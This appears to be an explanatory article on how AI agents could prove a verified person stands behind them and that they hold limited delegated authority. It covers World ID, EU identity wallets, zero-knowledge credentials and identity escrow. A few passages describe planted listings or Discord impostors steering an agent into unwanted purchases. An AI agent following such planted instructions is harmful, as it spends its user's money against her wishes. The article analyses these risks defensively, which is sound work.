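To set up the expanded version, Maya connects her World ID to an interface called ToolRouter, generates an API key and gives it to her agent. Supported agents include Claude Code and OpenClaw. If an attacker copies the key, his agent can use Maya's verification to present itself as backed by a real person.

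In the earlier set-up, the agent uses its wallet's private key instead. This is safer in one respect, because the key never travels over the network. But Worldcoin's instructions cover wallets whose private key the agent holds directly, so malicious software on the agent's computer could copy the key.

A site using AgentKit therefore learns only that a verified person once registered the wallet and that whoever sent the request can use the wallet's key. The site can't tell whether they are the same person, or whether the person who registered the wallet knows what the sender is doing.

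A thief who has the key to Maya's agent could buy the one ticket she is allowed before she tries to buy it herself. The seller would then reject her as a repeat buyer, and she would have trouble complaining, because the seller doesn't know who bought the first ticket. The new recovery features for World IDs don't solve this by themselves, because they help her regain control of her own account, while the thief is using her agent's key.

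Lending is harder to prevent than theft. Suppose a tout can resell a €60 ticket for €200. He makes €140 on each one, so he can offer fifty people €20 each to use their World IDs and still earn €6,000:

50 × (€200 − €60) − 50 × €20 = €6,000

None of the fifty people has to give the tout a phone or an eye scan. Each can register a wallet that he controls, which takes a few minutes. Because one person can register several wallets, a lender can keep her money in a different one. Browserbase notes that an agent can use one key pair both to pay and to prove that a person is behind it, so someone with only one wallet might be reluctant to lend it and give the tout access to her money.

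Proof of personhood still makes the tout's business harder. Instead of fifty email addresses, which cost almost nothing, he now needs to recruit and pay fifty people, any of whom might report him. The limit works best when an extra use is worth little, as with Exa's free searches.

A seller could ban lenders only if it could recognize them later. If each concert has a different label, a lender who returns next month will have a new nullifier and a clean record. AgentKit's permanent identifier would make a ban possible, but it would also let the seller track honest buyers.

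A better defence for concerts would be for the seller to ask for a new World ID proof at the door, using the same label as for the purchase. Only the phone of the person whose World ID bought the ticket would produce the same nullifier, so the lender would have to come along or hand over her phone for the tout's customer to get in. But Maya could no longer give her ticket to a friend if she fell ill.

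### An identifier that every site can see

World ID's proofs protect Maya against tracking because each site gets a different nullifier. AgentKit gives up much of this protection because Maya registers a wallet only once, and every site that looks it up in AgentBook finds the same identifier. If her agent uses AgentKit at a ticket seller and a pharmacy, the two can compare records and see that they share a customer.

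Using a separate wallet for each site would not help her. Exa can count all of a person's agents together only because AgentBook links that person's wallets to one identifier. The pharmacy and the ticket seller can tell from the same link that two different wallets belong to one customer.

Because AgentBook is on a blockchain, even people who have never dealt with Maya can list the wallets that share her identifier. If her agent pays from these wallets, those transactions are public too. The records don't include Maya's name, but one purchase with a delivery address would be enough to link her to all of them.

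This falls short of the 2024 proposal, in which services could not link a person's pseudonyms even by working together. The Defiant, following World's announcement, describes an agent that can prove a real person stands behind it "without revealing who that person is". That description is true of a single visit but does not cover whether sites can link several visits, and users could easily assume that they can't.

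The weakness comes from AgentKit's design, not from the idea of agents proving that a person is behind them. Maya's phone could instead issue her agent a separate proof for each site, with a nullifier that only that site sees. All her agents would still share one limit at each site because they would present the same nullifier there. But she would have to approve each new site or give the agent a secret for making the proofs, which a thief could steal. World says that AgentKit's first release uses its existing architecture and that it plans a more advanced version.

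### Iris scans and the people left out

Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents* quotes a paper in which World claims that proof of humanity, if well implemented, removes the need for more invasive monitoring. The claim has some merit, because a seller that trusts World's proofs has less reason to ask Maya for a passport or to study how she moves her mouse.

But Maya first has to let a company scan her iris, which, like her voice, she can't replace. According to the proposal, a scanner might also contain a hidden flaw or back door. World has published plans of the Orb, so outsiders can study the design, but that doesn't prove that the Orb in front of Maya matches the plans.

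Scanners also make mistakes, and these become more common as the network grows. Suppose an iris scanner confuses two different people once in a billion comparisons. An applicant whom World compares with 18 million earlier ones then has this chance of a false match:

18,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1.8%

The system would wrongly flag about one newcomer in 56 as already enrolled. The true error rate may be far lower, but the calculation shows why a device accurate enough to unlock a phone may not be accurate enough to detect duplicate enrollments. The researchers warn that error rates can also differ between demographic groups. Issuers therefore need an appeals process, but people who appeal may have to reveal their identity.

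Others will never be scanned. They may live far from an Orb, have an eye condition, or object to the scan. What they lose depends on the site. At Exa, an agent without the proof pays for its searches. Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, gives such an agent a standard browser instead of one that anti-bot companies recognize. These penalties are modest, but others could be more serious. The hat shop gave its discount only to agents backed by a verified person, and a ticket seller that restricted its tickets in the same way would shut out everyone else.

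*Personhood Credentials*, a 2025 paper, reports on interviews in October 2024 that asked 23 adults in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom what they thought of such credentials. These participants are unlikely to be the people left out. Of the 23, 87% had at least a bachelor's degree, 65% had a background in technology, and all already used services that made them prove they were people. Their preferences may help designers, but these interviews can't show how a refugee without documents or an older person without a smartphone would cope.

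A seller that accepts only World also makes itself and its customers dependent on World. If World wrongly cancelled Maya's credential or left the Netherlands, she could not buy a ticket. If the seller accepted a second issuer, people could exceed the limit by enrolling with both, unless the issuers compared their lists of enrolled people. That comparison would create the kind of central record that the proposal tries to avoid.

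### Courts and regulators

Several governments have objected to how World collects biometric data. The Defiant lists suspensions and investigations in Kenya, Spain, Portugal, Hong Kong and South Korea. Some governments have since lifted their restrictions, so a past suspension may no longer be in force.

In 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled that Worldcoin had illegally collected biometric data from Kenyans in 2023, violating the country's data protection laws. Spanish authorities ordered World to delete all the iris data it had collected in Spain because they found its handling of the data inadequate.

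World's general defence is that its zero-knowledge proofs let people show they are unique without sharing personal information. That addresses concerns about what sites learn when Maya uses her World ID. But the Kenyan and Spanish decisions were about World's collection of scans at the Orb, which a proof made later on her phone doesn't affect.

An order to delete iris data also conflicts with the limit of one credential per person. World can't recognize Maya when she enrols again unless it keeps some data derived from her iris. The 2024 proposal suggests that people should be able to have an issuer forget them, but the issuer would then have to stop them from enrolling, buying a ticket, asking to be forgotten and enrolling again. Short-lived credentials wouldn't prevent this, but the issuer could make people wait until the sale was over before they enrolled again.

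### What Maya still has to prove

Suppose Maya has a World ID and her agent's key is safe. The agent finds a seller that uses AgentKit, signs the challenge and asks for one ticket. To enforce its one-ticket rule, the seller looks up her identifier, finds no earlier sale and accepts the order without learning her name.

The signature doesn't show that Maya asked for the ticket. The signed text contains the site's address, the wallet's address, a nonce, the time and a sentence about proving that a real human backs the agent, but it doesn't mention a concert or a price. If an impostor on Discord had told the agent to buy the ticket, or a planted listing had steered it to the wrong concert, the agent would have signed the same kind of text, and the seller would have accepted it.

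According to ClawHub, a plugin for OpenClaw can pause an agent before it uses certain tools and require a World-backed proof that a person approves. Maya could set it to interrupt every purchase. The plugin would then have to check that the proof came from her World ID, because the impostor could use his own to produce a valid proof that a verified person approved. It would also have to show her the ticket and the price. Users can avoid repeated requests by letting one approval cover a whole session or agent, but a session-wide approval would not show that Maya wanted a particular ticket.

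Proof of personhood doesn't show that the agent may spend Maya's money either. If the agent pays from the same wallet it uses for AgentKit, its only spending limit may be the balance. Maya could put €60 in the wallet, which would cap her loss but not stop the agent from spending it all on something else. A signed limit on the price, item and seller would protect her better.

Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World began offering banks its tools in October 2026, combining proof of humanity, checks that a live person is present, and verification of AI agents. Such checks could make it harder to open accounts for invented people. But Maya's bank would still have to connect the proof to her account to approve her payment.

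World can't prove that Maya qualifies for the residents' discount, because an iris scan doesn't show that she lives in Utrecht. The seller still needs her credential from the city.

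## Government identity wallets and zero-knowledge proofs of permission

Maya may soon be able to keep her proof of residence in a digital wallet app. Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 requires every member state to provide a European Digital Identity Wallet by 24 December 2026, though using one is voluntary. The wallet holds digital versions of documents such as identity cards, driving licences and education records.

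The regulation also requires the wallet's technical framework to prevent issuers from obtaining data that would let them track how people use their credentials, and to support techniques that ensure unlinkability. *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) notes that the published text said "unlikeability" until it was corrected in April 2025.

Most EU countries are late in delivering their identity wallets. Only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Romania had launched its ROWallet by then, according to Liang's *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026). On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) cited a Latvian official who expected almost no country to meet the deadline. These reports may differ in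 what they count as a delivered wallet, because the European Commission is still writing the certification requirements and a country can release an app before it can be certified.

The rules do little for a person who wants to give an agent limited authority. The regulation's list of facts that wallets should be able to carry includes powers to represent a person or company, so Maya might use a wallet to show that she may act for her mother. But the list has no category for software agents, and the regulation requires the wallet to stay under its user's sole control. Maya can approve a disclosure herself, but she has no standard way to let her agent prove her residence while she is at work.

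*Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) finds the same gap in identity systems generally, because their designers assumed people would present credentials by hand. The paper proposes a "delegation grant" separate from the credential. The city would vouch for Maya's residence, and Maya would sign a grant specifying what her agent may do. She could then cancel the grant without losing the credential.

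### The signature that gives Maya away

The wallet relies on salted hashes, so Maya's visits can be linked through the city's unchanging signature, the expiry date or her phone's public key.

A person who used a new credential for each seller might need thousands, as Frigo and shelat (2024) point out in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, and the city that issued them could still recognize every one. Frigo and shelat write that the issuer's ability to recognize credentials has delayed some uses of mdoc, a common format for mobile driving licences that the EU wallet also uses.

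Cryptographers raised the problem with the EU in 2024. In *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital Identity's ARF #200*, reposted by prplcdclnw, they argued that the wallet's design fell short of the regulation's privacy requirements. They saw no way to repair it fully and called for a larger redesign, recommending BBS, a family of signatures for anonymous credentials. In LOAD's *eIDAS Joint Statement Technical Implementation ARF 1.4*, from August 2024, the signatories said they would have to warn the public against using the wallet if the EU went ahead with the proposal, and that they would consider going to the European Court of Justice.

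The official response has been cautious. According to version 2.4 of the wallet's technical blueprint, quoted in slides from an IETF meeting, the Commission is testing zero-knowledge proofs for age checks, and the results could lead to their use in the wallet. The age-check specification was to include Frigo and shelat's system as an experimental feature. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, went further in its *Response to ARF Discussion topics*, which recommends considering zero-knowledge proofs as the default for every wallet transaction, even when users must identify themselves.

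The blueprint has since reached version 3.0, which focuses on testing whether wallets conform to it. Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0* reports that future versions should bring small fixes rather than major changes. The redesign that the cryptographers asked for therefore looks unlikely soon. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups were still warning in September that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

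Flamini and colleagues attribute the delay to the wallet's early focus on national identity cards. These have to meet a high security standard that allows only approved cryptography, which doesn't include zero-knowledge proofs. Someone opening a bank account has to give her name anyway, so she loses little privacy without these proofs. Maya's discount is more like an age check, because the seller needs only one fact and not her identity.

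### Proving something about an ordinary signature

Frigo and shelat, who work at Google, designed their system, Longfellow, for credentials that governments already issue. Many issuers own signing hardware that supports only the older signature methods RSA and ECDSA, and they seem unwilling to replace it. A phone's secure element, a tamper-resistant chip that stores private keys, can also usually sign only with those methods.

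Without Longfellow, Maya's phone would send her credential to the seller, whose software would check it. With Longfellow, the phone proves that the credential would pass:

| Public | Hidden |
|---|---|
| The city's public key | The credential and the city's signature on it |
| The words "city" and "Utrecht" | The salt for that fact |
| Data from this session, including the seller's nonce | The phone's public key and its signature on the session data |
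| The current time | The credential's start and expiry dates |

The proof shows that the city signed the credential, that the credential contains the salted hash of "Utrecht" and has not expired, and that the phone named in it signed the session data. The seller never receives either signature, so it has nothing to match with another visit.

To make the proof, software rewrites these checks as a circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications that ends in 0 if every check passes. The phone then proves to the seller that it did the arithmetic correctly, using a method called sumcheck, which replaces one long sum with a few checks at random points.

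For example, let g(a, b) = 1 + 3a + 2ab. The phone sends 12 as the claimed sum of g over all four pairs where a and b are each 0 or 1.

1. The phone adds up g over both values of b and sends the result, 2 + 8a. The seller puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 10, and confirms that they add up to 12.
2. The seller picks a random value for a, say 5. The formula gives 42.
3. The phone sends g with a fixed at 5, which is 16 + 10b. The seller puts in 0 and 1, gets 16 and 26, and confirms that they add up to 42.
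4. The seller picks a random value for b, say 7. The formula gives 86, and so does g(5, 7).

If the claimed total were wrong, the phone would have to send a false formula at some step. A false formula agrees with the true one at very few points, so the seller's random choice of point would almost certainly expose it. The chance that a false total passes the check is at most vd/F, where v is the number of variables, d is the highest power to which any variable appears, and F is the size of the number system. Longfellow uses values of F around 2¹²⁸ or larger.

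Each layer of the circuit is a sum of this kind over the layer before it, so the seller can work back from the final 0 to the inputs. The phone's formulas would leak information about the credential, so the phone sends only commitments to them. It then uses a second proof system, Ligero, to prove in zero knowledge that the committed formulas would have passed the seller's checks.

On a Pixel 6 Pro phone, Frigo and shelat's system took 1.17 seconds to prove that someone with an mdoc was over 18, and 0.68 seconds to check the proof. Hashing the document, which could be up to 2,231 bytes, was the largest part of the computation. For a simplified 183-byte credential, the phone took 0.47 seconds and produced a 291 KB proof. Some earlier systems for ordinary signatures took a minute or more and needed a trusted setup, in which someone generates shared parameters and must destroy the secret values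 used to make them.

Eid-privacy's comparison *crescent longfellow showdown* (2025) reports that Longfellow has had an outside security review and that its developers have fixed the serious problems found. It also reports that adapting Longfellow to new formats or new kinds of request takes a lot of expertise. The published timings don't include a revocation check, which Frigo and shelat describe as a possible extension.

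### BBS signatures

A BBS signature covers a list of facts, and its mathematical structure makes short proofs easy. The holder can disguise the signature differently each time they present it and prove that the hidden original is valid, without turning the whole document check into a circuit.

BBS would be much faster if phones supported it. The difficulty is showing that the credential belongs to the phone presenting it, since secure elements can't perform the kind of operation that BBS needs. Flamini and colleagues give rough estimates for the ways round this:

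| City signs with | Phone signs with | Time to prove | Proof size | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBS | A BBS-friendly signature | 10 ms | 1 KB | The city's system and the phone's secure hardware |
| BBS | ECDSA, with a small circuit | 350 ms | 1.5 KB | The city's system |
| BBS | ECDSA, without a circuit | 350 ms | 125 KB | The city's system |
| ECDSA | ECDSA, as in Longfellow | 400 ms | 300 KB | Neither |

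Longfellow's speed is now close to that of the BBS versions that work with existing phones. Its proofs are large, which could matter for an agent that visits hundreds of sites but hardly matters for Maya, who makes one purchase. The stronger argument for BBS is that its proofs are simpler to standardize and extend. For instance, a person could use a proof of under 5 KB to hide which of 64 issuers signed her credential. This would be useful for an age check, where the issuer's name reveals her nationality, but Maya's seller has to know that Utrecht signed her credential.

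Neither Longfellow nor BBS is fully safe from quantum computers. Longfellow's proof depends only on a hash function, which quantum computers are not expected to break, but they could forge the ECDSA signature underneath it, as well as BBS signatures. Old showings would still stay private, according to Flamini and colleagues, who describe current designs as having quantum-resistant privacy but not quantum-resistant protection against forgery. Either is therefore a better choice than ARC, the rate-limited credential whose showings a future quantum computer might link.

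### Proving that a request is allowed

A proof of residence doesn't mention a purchase. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández define a proof that one particular request meets a policy. It has a public part, x, which the service sees, and a hidden part, w:

x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t)

w = (sk, ρ, attributes, q, c)

Here q is the full request and c is its context, such as the risk level or the state of the session. Their hashes, h_q and h_c, are public. The policy's identifier, pid, is a hash of its code and version number, n is a nonce and t is the time. The agent has a secret key, sk, and a random value, ρ, which together produce its public identifier. The proof shows that the prover knows hidden values for which

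Commit(sk, ρ) = id

H(q) = h_q

H(c) = h_c

Policy(attributes, q, c) = 1

where 1 means that the policy allows the request. The attributes are private facts that the policy depends on, such as where Maya lives.

Each part of x prevents a different misuse. If another agent copies the proof and replaces id with its own identifier, the proof fails. The paper calls this principal binding, although "principal" here means the agent rather than the person it acts for. Changing the ticket changes h_q, so a proof for one order can't authorize another. If the seller narrows its discount to residents over 65, the policy gets a new identifier and proofs made under the old rule stop working.

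A copied proof is still valid, so the proof alone can't prevent replay. The gateway, the program that checks requests, therefore keeps a list of used nonces and rejects old timestamps. This works only because the proof covers the nonce n and the timestamp t. Otherwise, an attacker could attach a fresh nonce to an old proof. Someone who hacked the gateway could switch off the replay check but still couldn't move a proof to another agent, request or policy.

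The prototype implements part of this. Its public statement contains the agent's identifier, a hash of the planned actions, a nonce and a time. On a desktop computer, it took 352 milliseconds to make a proof and 309 to check it, including program startup, and the proof was 805 bytes. The statement doesn't name the policy, which is fixed in the circuit, and nothing ties the proof to its context. The prototype also needs a trusted setup, has had no independent audit of its circuit and would not withstand an attack by a quantum computer.

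The prototype's circuit is also almost certainly too small to compute the SHA-256 hash of the plan, which the paper's equations require. It has 531 constraints, the basic equations that the proof has to satisfy. Frigo and shelat needed 29,725 to express one block of SHA-256 in Circom, the language the prototype also uses. If ordinary software computes the hash instead, the proof is tied to that hash but doesn't show that the hashed plan obeys the policy. The prototype is better evidence that such proofs can be small and quick than that they can already enforce a rule on a real order.

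### Passing authority on without names

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández cover one agent dealing with one gateway. If Maya's agent hires a booking firm, the firm also has to prove that its authority came from her and is no broader than what she granted. They suggest the usual rule that each party in the chain may pass on only the authority it received or less, but leave the details to later work.

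In 2009, Belenkiy and colleagues published a scheme for delegatable anonymous credentials, which lets participants pass on authority without revealing who they are. Each participant has a secret key and can use any number of unrelated pseudonyms. Suppose the city gives Maya a credential, Maya delegates it to her agent, and the agent delegates it to the booking firm. The firm can prove that it holds authority three steps from the city without revealing Maya, her agent or any of their pseudonyms.

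In the 2009 scheme, each participant passes on a proof that the signatures exist instead of the signatures themselves, because each signature names the next key. The next participant adds a link and randomizes the whole proof again, so nobody can match it with the version they passed on. The seller learns who started the chain and how many links it has. The proof grows with each link, but this matters little for a chain of three.

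This hides more than the opaque identifiers Karp proposed, because the seller can't see even meaningless labels. It also makes his revocation problem harder. If Maya dismisses the booking firm, the seller can't look for the firm's label in the chain, so the firm would have to prove that no link in its chain has been cancelled. The basic scheme also passes on authority without a spending cap, so a developer would have to add limits and prove that each link kept or narrowed them.

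### Maya's proof

For Maya's purchase, the pieces fit together roughly as follows. On Thursday, she uses her phone to sign a permission that names the residents' ticket, a limit of €60, an expiry time and her agent's public key. On Friday, her agent finds the ticket for €58 and proves to the seller:

1. The city signed a credential that says "Utrecht", is in date and contains a phone's public key.
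2. That phone signed a permission that covers this ticket, has not expired and contains an agent's public key.
3. The price is no higher than the limit in the permission.
4. That agent signed this order, together with the seller's nonce and the time.

The seller sees the city's public key, the order, the nonce and the time, but not Maya's name, either device's key or the €60 limit. For the third condition, a range proof like the one Anonymous Credit Tokens uses for hidden balances shows that the limit minus the price (6000 − 5800 = 200 cents) isn't negative. From this, the seller learns only that the limit is at least €58.

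Based on Frigo and shelat's measurements, this proof would take roughly 1.3 seconds on the same phone. It contains three signatures instead of two, which would add about 0.03 seconds, and hashing a short permission would add less than 0.1. The harder job would be to write and check the new circuit, and to persuade wallet makers to let a phone's credential key sign permissions in advance.

Maya's agent can make the proof while she is away only if it has her credential. With salted hashes, she can give the agent the signed document and the salt for "Utrecht" while keeping the salt for her birth date. If the agent's files leak, whoever gets them learns where she lives and has a signature that could identify her credential elsewhere, but doesn't learn her age.

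Unlinkability also makes it easier for the agent to use the same permission at two sellers, so Maya's payment firm would still have to track the total spent, as with signed mandates. The one-ticket rule needs a nullifier, which is computed from a secret that the city signs without seeing.

### What a valid proof can't prevent

The proof covers the order at the moment the agent makes it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that it doesn't force the software to carry out the order described, and that circumstances can change between the check and the action. If a planted listing misleads Maya's agent after she has signed the permission, the agent can still produce a valid proof for a bad seat. They suggest adding evidence from the moment of execution, such as signed receipts or a report from protected hardware about which program ran. The hardware report wouldn't reveal that the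 program had relied on a false listing.

If Maya's phone is stolen, the secure element stops the thief from copying the key, but it still signs for anyone who can unlock the phone. Maya can ask the city to revoke her credential, but sellers never see its serial number, so they can't check it against a list of revoked ones. Her phone would have to prove that its hidden credential is not on the list. She also needs a separate way to cancel the permission she signed on Thursday, because her agent can use it without the phone.

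Abuse can also grow quickly. Suppose somebody extracts the key from one phone and runs a website that supplies proofs of Utrecht residence to anyone who pays. Sellers would notice an ordinary credential's signature appearing thousands of times and block it, but every Longfellow proof looks new. Frigo and shelat call this potential for large-scale abuse the most critical obstacle to anonymous credentials, and it is the main reason they require the phone's chip to take part each time the credential is shown. Flamini and colleagues describe tying credentials to a device in this way as only a partial solution. It makes mass copying harder, but the owner can still lend the phone or answer requests for other people.

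Usage limits, like those in anonymous bot authentication, would reduce the damage, but they don't help a seller who has already suffered a loss and wants to know whom to sue.

### Identity escrow

Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank proposed identity escrow in 1998 as a way to identify such a person. Maya stays anonymous to the seller, but a named third party can reveal who she is under agreed conditions.

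Her phone encrypts an identifier from her credential with the escrow holder's public key:

E = Encrypt(escrow holder's public key, Maya's identifier, fresh randomness)

It sends E with the proof, which now also shows that E contains the identifier in the credential the city signed, so she can't encrypt a false name. The seller can confirm that E is genuine but can't open it, and the fresh randomness gives each seller a different E. If the seller later convinces a court that the buyer committed fraud, the escrow holder decrypts E.

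*Binding Agent ID* argues that others need proof tying an AI agent's critical actions to a liable human, because AI systems have no legal status of their own and the law attributes an agent's actions to the person it acts for. Escrow could provide this proof without revealing that person's name to every seller. It would help people who have no remedy under proof of personhood, such as a buyer cheated by an agent whose owner nobody can identify.

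One argument against escrow is the power it gives the key holder, whose single key can open every E that sellers have stored, including those from years ago. Maya might never find out that somebody had used it. A government could also pass a law that widens the conditions for using the key after people have relied on the old ones. A person who attends a banned political meeting, or buys a book about an illness she wants to hide, has to consider who may hold the key in ten years. Splitting the key among three bodies and requiring two of them to cooperate would protect against one dishonest employee, but not against a law that binds all three.

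Escrow also weakens the protection against future quantum computers. The zero-knowledge proof may stay private permanently, but a quantum computer could decrypt E, which contains Maya's identity, if E was encrypted with today's common methods. If the city held the key, it could also track people's transactions, an ability the EU regulation requires wallet designers to keep from issuers.

The name in E can also be the wrong one. If a thief uses Maya's phone, or a planted listing misleads her agent, escrow reveals Maya's name to the seller. A court can start with her, and she may then have to prove that she wasn't responsible.

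For a €58 ticket, the risks of escrow seem greater than the benefit. The seller gets its money before the concert and can refuse entry to someone with an invalid ticket. If the seller needs a name after a serious fraud, a court can ask the payment firm, which knows whose account paid. Escrow makes more sense when an anonymous customer could do far more damage than their payment would cover, as when someone rents a car through an agent. Even then, a deposit or insurance might cover the loss without creating a key that can identify every customer.
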